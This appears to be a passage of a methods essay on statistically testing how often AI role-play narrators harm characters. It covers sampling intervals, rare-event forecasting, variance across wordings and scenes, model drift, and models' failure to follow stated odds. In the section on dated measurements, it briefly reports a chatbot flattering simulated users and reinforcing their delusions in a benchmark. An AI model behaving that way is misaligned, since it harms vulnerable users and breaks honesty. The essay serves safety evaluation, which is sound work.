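Seeing an outcome once is a much weaker result than estimating its rate. One death in 299 rollouts gives an exact interval for the death rate from below 0.01% to about 1.9%, so the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower bound.

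A large difference between two small samples can also be due to chance. If one narrator harms the character in 3 of 20 rollouts and another in 8 of 20, an interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from −3 to 48 percentage points, so the first narrator could be slightly harsher. Larsen recommends three samples per request for labeling the request, but three are far too few to estimate a rate, since one harsh outcome in three is compatible with any rate from 1% to 91%.

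These figures apply to rollouts from a single frozen state. An experimenter who pools several scenes needs a correction, because rollouts from the same scene tend to resemble one another. The formulas also leave out judge error, which does not shrink with more rollouts.

### Stopping when the result looks right

All these calculations assume that the experimenter chooses the number of rollouts in advance. An experimenter who watches the results and stops when they look right can get a misleading rate and an interval that misses the true rate too often.

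The extreme case is a player who retries until the character dies, then reports one death in however many attempts it took. If the true rate is 10%, the rates reported by many such players would average 25.6%. The average is too high because one player in ten gets a death on the first attempt and reports 100%, and the low rates from players with long runs of survivals don't fully offset this.

A more careful experimenter might calculate a 95% interval after each batch of rollouts and stop as soon as it excludes the 10% rate that a developer claims. But each check adds another chance of wrongly rejecting that rate. If the rate is correct and the experimenter checks after each of ten equal batches, the chance of rejecting it at some point is about 19% under the normal approximation. With no limit on the number of batches, a wrong rejection is eventually certain.

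Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, suggests stopping once the estimate has settled, which took roughly 20 to 50 responses per prompt in those experiments. For a rare outcome, the estimate can settle on the wrong value, even though the rule does not favour a high rate or a low one. If the true rate is 3%, there is a 54% chance that the first 20 rollouts contain no harsh outcome, in which case the running estimate stays at zero throughout and appears to have settled.

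An experimenter who wants to check the results along the way can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each rollout, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The experimenter can then stop at any moment and for any reason. In one simple version, the interval after *s* harsh outcomes in *n* rollouts keeps every rate *p* for which

(*n* + 1) × P(*s* harsh outcomes in *n* rollouts, given *p*) > 0.05

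This makes the interval wider. With 0 harsh outcomes in 20 rollouts, its upper limit is 26% instead of 17%. With 30 in 200, it runs from 8% to 25%, compared with 11% to 21% for the Wilson interval. When rollouts take little compute, it is simpler to fix their number beforehand.

### Many prompts or many samples per prompt

Safety tests of language models often take a single response to each of many prompts. Broadwater compared three responses per prompt with up to 100. The test covered four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) and used about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that sorts requests by type of risk. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and anything other than a safe, coherent response counted as a failure. With three responses per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly the same safety score, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 responses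 per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), makes the bolder claim that shallow evaluation "systematically underestimates" operational risk. The two papers share an author, a method, a set of models and their calibration figures, so neither independently confirms the other.

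The claim is mistaken if it is about the average failure rate. If harm never occurs in 80 of 100 role-play scenes and occurs in 10% of rollouts in the other 20, the average rate is 2%. Running each scene once will produce two harsh outcomes on average, which is also a rate of 2%. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, and more rollouts per scene would reduce the noise without changing the expected value.

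What a shallow test misses is the number of scenes in which harm is possible.

| Rollouts per scene | Average rate found | Risky scenes found, out of 20 | Scenes with no harsh outcome, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 98 |
| 3 | 2% | 5.4 | 94.6 |
| 50 | 2% | 19.9 | 80.1 |

The values in the last column fall even though the narrator has not changed. A model that fails intermittently should therefore have a perfect record on fewer prompts after repeated sampling, as Broadwater found.

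Broadwater's own results show that the average failure rate can be detected even with few samples per prompt. In the calibration data, the pooled failure rate was above zero with one response per prompt. The *Reliability Gaps* paper reports an average failure rate of 14.4% from three responses per prompt, even though 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failure in any of the three.

The scoring explains part of the gap between Gemma's score of 0.978 and its failure rate of 19.5%, because responses that neither refuse nor provide harmful content get half credit. With 100 responses per prompt, 80.5% of Gemma's responses got full credit and 14.1% got half, for a score of 0.876. Three responses to each of the same prompts should have averaged about the same, with a standard error below 0.02, but the reported 0.978 is about six standard errors higher. Something besides the number of responses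 must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the judging, so the comparison is poor evidence about the effect of repeated sampling.

Better evidence on intermittent failures comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, first with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

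| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The increase is partly due to the change of decoding method, since greedy decoding discards every unlikely response. False alarms could also account for some of it. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if the model never did anything harmful. The differences between models are more informative, because the same judge scored all of them. If its false alarms were equally common for every model, they cannot have exceeded the 17.9% found for Olmo.

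How to divide rollouts among role-play scenes depends on which rate matters. A company that wants the average death rate across its whole game should spread its rollouts over many scenes. To learn whether the character can die in one scene, it needs many rollouts of that scene.

### Forecasting the worst of many scenes

An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. It would still occur about ten times a day in a game where players reach the scene 100,000 times a day. Researchers have developed two methods for safety testing that can study such rare outcomes without running that many rollouts.

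Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a prompt which has never caused a failure may still have a small probability of causing one. They estimate this probability for each prompt in a test set and use the highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. It takes the ten highest scores and, for each, calculates the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that plotting the logarithm of that share against the score should give a roughly straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten points and extend it to shares too small for the test set to contain.

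In practice, −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 scenes with these invented results:

| Rank of the scene | Probability of death | −log₁₀ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 3 |
| Worst in 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 2 |
| Worst in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 1.33 |
| Worst in 100,000 (forecast) | 12.9% | 0.89 |

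The last column falls by a third at each step. The developer would forecast from 1,000 scenes that, in the worst of 100,000 scenes, the character dies about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions about dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the ten worst. A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to worry about a one-in-a-million risk, but too imprecise to distinguish a 5% death rate from a 30% one.

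In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling responses. This shortcut doesn't work for stories, because a narrator can describe the same death in many ways, and the probability of one sentence isn't the probability of the death. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the forecast probability for the worst prompt was off by 17 percentage points on average. The same procedure with six-turn stories would take at least six million narrator replies, or at least 600,000 if it used only 1,000 scenes.

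Another limitation is that the method forecasts the worst of many scenes rather than the rate for a single frozen state. It needs at least ten scenes in which the outcome has already occurred. If the guards spared the character in all 300 rollouts of one scene, there is no probability to extrapolate from. The method also assumes that scenes in the game resemble those in the test, which may well be false when players seek out conflict.

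### Sampling from an altered narrator

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a rare outcome occurs for one fixed prompt. They use importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They sample from an altered model that produces the outcome more often, then correct the result to get the rate for the original model.

1. Build several altered versions of the narrator in which deaths are more common. Angell and colleagues do this by adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs, without retraining it.
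2. Choose one version, using a small part of the test set. The best choice is a version whose deaths resemble those the original would write, which may not be the version with the most deaths.
3. Sample rollouts from that version and have a judge mark the deaths.
4. Give each death a weight, equal to the probability of its text under the original narrator divided by its probability under the altered one.
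5. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of rollouts, including those without a death.

For *k* rollouts *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, with *p* for the original model's probabilities, *q* for the altered model's, and *f* equal to 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

rate = (1/*k*) × Σ (*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)) × *f*(*x*ᵢ)

Suppose the original narrator kills the character in 1 rollout out of 1,000 and the altered one does so in half, with every possible death 500 times as likely as before. Each death then has a weight of 1/500. In 500 rollouts, the altered narrator produces about 250 deaths, whose weights add up to 0.5. Dividing by the 500 rollouts gives an estimate of 0.1%. A sample of 500 rollouts from the original narrator would contain no deaths 61% of the time.

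The estimate has no systematic error as long as the altered model can produce every text that the original can. To guarantee this, Angell and colleagues can mix some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's at each token. On their benchmarks, the method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

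They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests that produced no harmful response in those samples. The method's smallest estimates were therefore not checked directly. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion.

Long stories are harder because a rollout's weight is the product of one ratio for every token. As a rough illustration, suppose the two models' probabilities differ at random by about 5% at each token. Over 100 tokens, the weights stay fairly even, and 500 rollouts are equivalent to about 390 equally weighted ones. Over 2,000 tokens, a few rollouts hold nearly all the weight, so the same 500 are equivalent to only three or four.

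Angell and colleagues limit this problem by switching back to the original model partway through a response, after which every ratio is 1. That works for refusals, which usually come early in a response, but switching back early could leave a death on turn 5 nearly as rare as before.

The method has been tested only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. A proposed extension to conversations adds a simulated user and multiplies the ratios for all the model's turns, but it is untested. The judge's mistakes also affect the method's estimates. The method requires access to the model's weights, so it cannot be used on hosted models such as Claude.

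An experimenter with a hosted narrator can instead use splitting, which divides a rare outcome into stages. Suppose the guards capture the character in 5% of rollouts and kill 2% of the characters they capture, so that 0.1% of rollouts end in death after capture. A thousand rollouts would give about 50 captures. Saving the state at each capture and continuing it 20 times would give another 1,000 rollouts and about 20 deaths, whereas 2,000 rollouts from the start would give about two. The 20 deaths provide less information than 20 independent ones would, because continuations of the same capture share its details. If one capture involved a vindictive captain, for example, its continuations could account for most of the deaths.

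## Variation across seeds, wordings, scenes and model versions

If 690 of 1,000 rollouts of the guards scene end harshly, the 95% interval for its outcome rate is 66% to 72%. That is a precise estimate for one scene, in one wording, on one version of a model. It is very weak evidence about how often a tavern brawl or a shipwreck would end harshly, and another 9,000 rollouts of the guards scene would not make it much stronger.

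Huang (2026) faced the same limit on a much larger scale in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in many different forms, for a total of 1.35 million requests. Each comparison still had at most 18 independent units, because each dilemma counted as one unit. Repeating the requests made the estimate for each dilemma more stable, but could not show how the models would respond to a new dilemma.

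### Where the variation comes from

Rollouts of the same frozen state differ because they use different seeds. Two wordings of the same facts, such as "charges the guards" and "runs at the guards", can have different outcome rates. Scenes differ in how dangerous they are and in how the model treats that kind of danger. A new model version can change all of these rates at once.

If a harsh outcome scores 1 and any other outcome 0, the variance of a single score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average rate over all scenes. For one model version, this total is the sum of the variance between scenes, between wordings of a scene, and between rollouts of one wording. Suppose that *p* is 50%, so the total is 0.25, and that the three parts are 0.065, 0.010 and 0.175. If an experimenter runs *S* scenes, with *W* wordings of each scene and *R* rollouts of each wording, the variance of the estimated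 average rate is

0.065/*S* + 0.010/(*S* × *W*) + 0.175/(*S* × *W* × *R*)

The table shows what this means for several ways of spending 1,000 rollouts.

| Scenes | Wordings per scene | Rollouts per wording | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 27.4 points |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 25.7 points |
| 40 | 1 | 25 | 4.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 points |
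| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 points |

Extra rollouts of the same wording reduce only the last term, extra wordings reduce the last two, and extra scenes reduce all three. If an experimenter cares only about the guards scene, the first term drops out, and 1,000 rollouts spread over ten wordings would be a very good design.

The formula assumes that each scene has its own wordings. If every scene shares a system prompt, its phrasing can push all the rates in the same direction, and adding scenes does not average that out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated this problem. As the number of test items grew, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around a value that depended on one prompt and one judge. In two of Messing's applications, safety ratings and political labels, the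 ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Running more rollouts on one model version does not reduce the variation between versions. Averaging over versions is rarely useful because a player interacts with only one version at a time, so it is usually better to report a separate rate for each.

### How large the parts were in a creative task

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured several of these parts together in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (January 2026). They gave 12 models ten different prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses to each prompt from each model. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each response.

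| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated draws | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Prompts affecting models differently | 12.1% | 10.8% |

The two columns come from the same responses, so how much the prompt matters depends on what the experimenter scores. A prompt could easily change how grim a story sounds while barely changing how often the character dies, or the reverse.

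The 36% for prompts combines the effects of wording with those of larger changes, because only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic one, such as adding spelling errors or reordering information. Others gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid generic ideas, which in a role-play would count as changing the instructions. The share for models also includes the effects of each provider's default settings, because Haase and colleagues did not standardise temperature.

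The 11% for repeated draws would probably be much higher for deaths in a story. Each originality score averaged about 48 ideas in a response, which removed much of the randomness, whereas each rollout of the guards scene gives a single 1 or 0. The study also used only one task, so it can't be used to estimate how much scenes differ.

The last row matters for comparisons between narrators. If a prompt makes one model harsher but leaves another unchanged, comparing them under that prompt alone could rank them in the wrong order.

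### How much rewording changes

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. They added typos, stray spaces and special characters, gave the model a persona, or paraphrased the question. For some models, these changes accounted for up to half of the variance in correctness. A single type of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

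That half is an upper limit on the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so they counted changes caused by random sampling as effects of wording. They acknowledge this, and repeated rollouts of each wording would separate random variation from the effect of wording.

Typos generally lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word- or letter-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier, which could explain the difference. People who play text games type quickly, so a realistic set of wording variants should include "i charge teh guards" as well as polished alternatives.

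Messing found much smaller effects. Four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that *Brittlebench* also includes, gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. All the wording terms together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score.

The two results are compatible, because a new wording can change many individual answers without changing the average. For example, rewording might raise the death rate from 30% to 49% in a tavern brawl and lower it from 69% to 50% in the guards scene. Each rate would move by 19 points, but the average over the two scenes would stay at 49.5%. Wording therefore matters more for the rate of one frozen state than for an average over 200 states.

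In Messing's safety data, the phrasing of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average on its own, and for another 12.4% through effects that differed between judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. Based on these figures, an experimenter with money for only one improvement would do better to add a second judge than a second phrasing.

Yes-or-no questions are particularly risky. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, strongly tended to answer "no" to both. When the models instead stated their decisions in free text and a separate model classified them, two families of judges agreed on 99.3% of the texts both had scored. A judge that only has to decide whether a character died may be less affected. An easy check would be to ask some judges whether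 the character came to harm and others whether the character escaped harm.

### Wording against temperature in military crisis simulations

None of these tests involved open-ended decisions in a story. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) provides the closest comparison of wording with random sampling. It described a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked each to write, in its own words, advice for the president of one of the countries involved.

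The researchers drew 20 responses at a time at temperature 1 and compared every pair using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They subtracted this similarity from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, restructuring the sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in content. All five models scored above that level.

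To isolate the effect of wording, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote two alternatives for each bullet point of the scenario and combined the versions at random into 20 equivalent prompts. They ran each prompt once at temperature 0. For most of the models they could compare, the responses differed about as much as repeated responses to one prompt at temperature 0.2, and for GPT-4 they differed less. Repeated responses to a single prompt at temperature 1 differed significantly more than the responses to the reworded prompts did at temperature 0.

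The abstract's claim that equivalent prompt variations can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling holds in the results only when the comparison is with very low temperatures, or for a second set of prompts that changed the crisis, the model's role and the country making the decision. For most models, those prompts produced differences comparable to those from sampling at temperatures of about 0.6 to 0.8. In a role-play they would count as new scenes, so the experiment suggests that changing the scene matters more than changing the wording, and that random draws at temperature 1 can matter as much as either.

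These results come from older models and measure inconsistency rather than harshness. Two stories in which the character dies, one by spear and one by drowning, would score as very different, while two accounts of the same fight could score as similar even if only one ends in a death. Running each prompt at temperature 0 can also exaggerate the importance of wording, because a small change in wording can easily flip a choice between nearly tied options. A better test for a narrator is to run each wording a few hundred times at the game's temperature and compare the outcome rates.

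### How many scenes, and how many rollouts of each

Rollouts of one scene tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 rollouts from 40 scenes contain less information than 1,000 from 1,000 scenes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the outcome variance that lies between scenes. ρ is 0 if every scene has the same outcome rate, and 1 if the character always comes to harm in some scenes and never in the others. If half the scenes have a rate of 77% and the other half 23%, ρ is about 0.3.

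With *m* rollouts of each scene, the variance of the average rate is larger than it would be for independent rollouts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of rollouts divided by the design effect. At a correlation of 0.3, 40 scenes with 25 rollouts each have a design effect of 8.2, so the 1,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 122 independent ones. Spreading the 1,000 rollouts over 200 scenes, with 5 each, lowers the design effect to 2.2 and raises the effective sample size to about 455.

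This seems to favour running every scene once, but new scenes also cost something. Someone has to write each one, check that it restores properly and perhaps adjust the rubric. If a new scene costs as much as *c* rollouts, the standard formula for the best number of rollouts per scene is

*m* = √(*c* × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

For *c* = 20 and ρ = 0.3, this gives 6.8, or about 7. The table compares several designs with a total budget equivalent to 5,400 rollouts.

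| Rollouts per scene | Scenes | Total rollouts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 257 | 257 |
| 7 | 200 | 1,400 | 500 |
| 25 | 120 | 3,000 | 366 |
| 100 | 45 | 4,500 | 147 |

The design with 100 rollouts per scene produces more than three times as many stories as the one with 7, but less than a third as much information about the average. The best number of rollouts per scene isn't very sensitive to the correlation ρ. It would be 13 at ρ = 0.1 and between 4 and 5 at ρ = 0.5, so a rough estimate of ρ from a pilot is enough. The pilot needs at least two rollouts of each scene, because with only one, differences between scenes can't be separated from random variation within them.

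Messing uses a similar formula with added terms for wordings and judges to divide a budget among all of them. For the safety data, the formula predicted that moving from one wording and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

### Standard errors that allow for clusters

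An experimenter who has already collected the rollouts can estimate the uncertainty without choosing a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. For *n* rollouts in total, where *s*ᵢ,*c* is the score of rollout *i* in scene *c* and *s̄* is the overall average, the formula is

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ,*c* − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ,*c* − *s̄*))

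SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all pairs of different rollouts from the same scene, counted in both orders. If rollouts of a scene tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the rollouts are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to SE.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H. In the example with 40 scenes and 25 rollouts each, it would be about 2.9. With fewer than about 30 scenes, the clustered standard error is unreliable.

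Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy. Suppose a story's outcome depends on one choice between two words, and the probability of the harsh word is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across scenes. At temperature 0, every rollout of a given scene has the same outcome, either harsh or gentle. This removes the randomness within each scene but triples the variance between scenes, which more repeats cannot reduce.

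It is more effective to run two narrators on the same scenes and analyse the difference within each scene. A scene that is dangerous under one narrator is usually dangerous under the other, so much of the variation between scenes cancels out. If the two narrators' scene rates are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, and each scene has many rollouts, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula in the paper implies a half.)

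Published results can omit the information needed for any of this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported four cases in which it produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Treating prompts as the units gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, so this interval does not measure the rate per response, which is the rate users encounter.

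The card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, the number could be from 4 to 20, or between 0.24% and 1.2% of all responses. For one of the four prompts, the card mentions a problem in about half of the sampled responses, which is a sign of strong clustering. A role-play report would have the same gap if it said that the character died in four of 328 scenes but not how often in each. Kaur recommends stating the unit, the count in that unit, the number of responses per prompt and the intraclass correlation.

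### Model versions as dated measurements

An outcome rate from a hosted model is specific to the date of testing as well as to the named model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, using 14 opening messages from SpiralBench. In this benchmark, one language model plays a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. Graders count negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and positive behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and weight each instance by its strength.

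In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour when tested through OpenAI's API. In early October, the balance had reversed under the same model name. A fixed version of GPT-5 graded the behaviour in both months. Human graders also found more positive than negative behaviour in October, though by a smaller margin, with average intensities per turn of 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative.

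A pinned checkpoint is supposed to prevent such changes, because its name refers to one fixed version of a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* instead used gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI describes as pointing to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a large change even under a pinned name, the GPT-4o checkpoint of 6 August 2024.

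In Liu's experiment, GPT-4o compared pairs of answers while a program learned which answering strategies GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how much practice on one kind of task affected the strategies the program later used on another. The effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026, but the same procedure gave exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that an unannounced update to GPT-4o is the only plausible explanation.

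### Update, serving layer or setup

A rate can change because the provider altered the model, because the experimenter's own program changed, or because something between the model and the experimenter changed. This intermediate layer can include a reseller, hidden instructions, safety filters and a router that sends some requests to other models, and its effects can be large. Kirgis and colleagues found an average negative intensity of 12.70 for ChatGPT-4o through the API and 7.40 on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offers that API model for testing the behaviour of the website.

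For ChatGPT-5, an update is the most likely explanation, because the name is meant to point to new versions as they are released. A difference in setup is less likely but possible, since the August data came from the original SpiralBench run, while Kirgis and colleagues collected the October data themselves. ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both runs, which is evidence against a general difference in procedure, but not against one that affected only ChatGPT-5.

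Liu's data make a silent update to the pinned checkpoint less likely. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment on the same checkpoint through a different API service and found average effects of about 1.0 to 1.25. If OpenAI had changed the checkpoint, the change should have appeared there too, unless OpenAI reversed it within weeks. The proxy service used for the May and June batches could instead have switched to another model or stopped working properly.

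The exact zeros also suggest a fault. The program picked strategies at random and adjusted their weights after every comparison, so even a model with no preferences should have produced slightly different weights each time. We would expect eight results of exactly zero if the program had received no usable judgments and never changed the weights. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result, with a preference score and accuracy of 0, as a data artifact. None of this proves that the proxy or the program was at fault, but either is a better explanation than a changed checkpoint.

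Additional runs can help to distinguish these causes. The most useful control is a model the experimenter has downloaded, whose weights cannot change.

| Cause of a changed rate | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The provider altered the model | The rate changes on every service that offers the model, but not for the downloaded control. |
| One service altered its layer | The rate changes on that service only. |
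| The experimenter's program or judge changed | The rate changes for the downloaded control as well. |

If the model is available only through the provider's service, an outsider cannot tell the first two causes apart. In either case, the rate that players experience has changed.

### What to record, and an anchor scene

The most useful record has one row per rollout. Each row lists the scene, the wording, the seed if there is one, the outcome class, the date and time, the service, and the model name that the service returned, including whether that name is pinned to one version or moves to new ones. The record needs the same details about the judge, because a hosted judge can also drift. If experimenters keep the full text of the rollouts, they can score old stories again with the current judge and compare the scores to see whether the judge has changed.

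An anchor scene is a frozen role-play state that the experimenter reruns at regular intervals with the same requests, settings and number of rollouts. It works best with an outcome rate near 50%, because a scene in which the character nearly always dies has little room to become harsher. Running 200 rollouts on each date gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 14 percentage points from 50%. Detecting a 10-point shift with the same probability takes about 385 rollouts on each date.

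*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a good approach to this. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should differ only by chance. For an anchor scene, that means running two batches on the first day. Kaplan also writes six paraphrases of each question and counts them as one unit, so that they aren't treated as independent evidence.

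To test what the method could detect, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The resulting drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so an overall score across all the questions would have missed it. A single anchor scene can miss changes in the same way, because a narrator could become gentler in sword fights but stay the same in shipwrecks. It is therefore safer to keep several anchor scenes of different kinds and report each rate separately.

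Reasoning can also hide drift. With reasoning off, the answers of one of Kaplan's models changed steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training grew, but with reasoning on, they hardly changed until that share reached 90%. If a narrator can run with reasoning on or off, the anchor scenes should therefore be run both ways.

Kaplan also states how large a change a test could have missed when it finds none. If 100 of 200 rollouts of the anchor scene end harshly in one month and 104 of 200 in the next, the 95% interval for the change is a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 12. The experimenter can rule out a 20-point rise but not a 10-point one.

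## Scenes with stated odds, where the correct rate is known

When the narrator's instructions state the odds of an outcome, the correct rate is known. Suppose the character reaches a gap between two rooftops, the player types that the character leaps, and the instructions include the sentence "The leap fails six times in ten". The correct failure rate is then 60%. Without stated odds, a narrator that lets the guards win in only 35% of rollouts may or may not be soft, because there is no agreed standard for how often they should win.

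An experimenter runs 100 rollouts, and the leap fails in 35. If the true failure rate is 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the shortfall of 25 points is about 5 standard errors. A narrator that followed the odds would produce 35 or fewer failures in less than one such experiment in a million. Fifty-five failures would be only about one standard error too low, which could easily be chance.

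The instructions must state the odds as a rule of the scene. If a companion on the roof remarks that six in ten jumpers fall, the companion could be wrong, or the character could be a better jumper than most. The instructions should also define failure, because otherwise a character who misses the far roof but catches the gutter could count as a success or a failure.

The 35 failures show that the narrator does not follow the stated odds, but this may not be because it is sparing the character. The main reason for doubt is that language models follow stated odds badly even when the choice harms nobody.

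### Choices with nothing at stake

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a coin flip 200 times and got heads 85% of the time. When they told it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times, and when they reversed the odds, it answered B all 200 times. The model evidently used the odds to choose a single answer.

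Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same pattern in eight models. They asked for a "1" with a given probability and a "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate requests at each probability. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only twice in 100 requests. Every model switched abruptly at about 50%, from almost always answering "0" to almost always answering "1". Low temperatures favour the most likely outcome, but raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, had almost no effect. Jang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to recover the 70/30 split.

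*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) is the largest of these tests. It covered 11 models and 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 independent requests for each combination. Most of the distributions, such as the normal distribution, have little to do with a leap that succeeds or fails. The closest is a choice between two outcomes, one with a 70% probability. One model matched this distribution but no others, and the other ten matched none of the 15. Seven of those ten missed the 70% rate by 29 to 32 percentage points, about as far as a model would if it always gave the likelier answer.

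Putting the choice into prose did not help when Zhao and colleagues had models describe a person in a coat, with seven colours equally likely. Llama-3.3-70B made 96% of the coats green. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, used short sentences that imply the odds without stating them. In one, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is 50.2%. In another, lightning strikes a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. On problems like the lightning one, none of the 12 models did better than a rule that always gives the more numerous option a probability of 100%.

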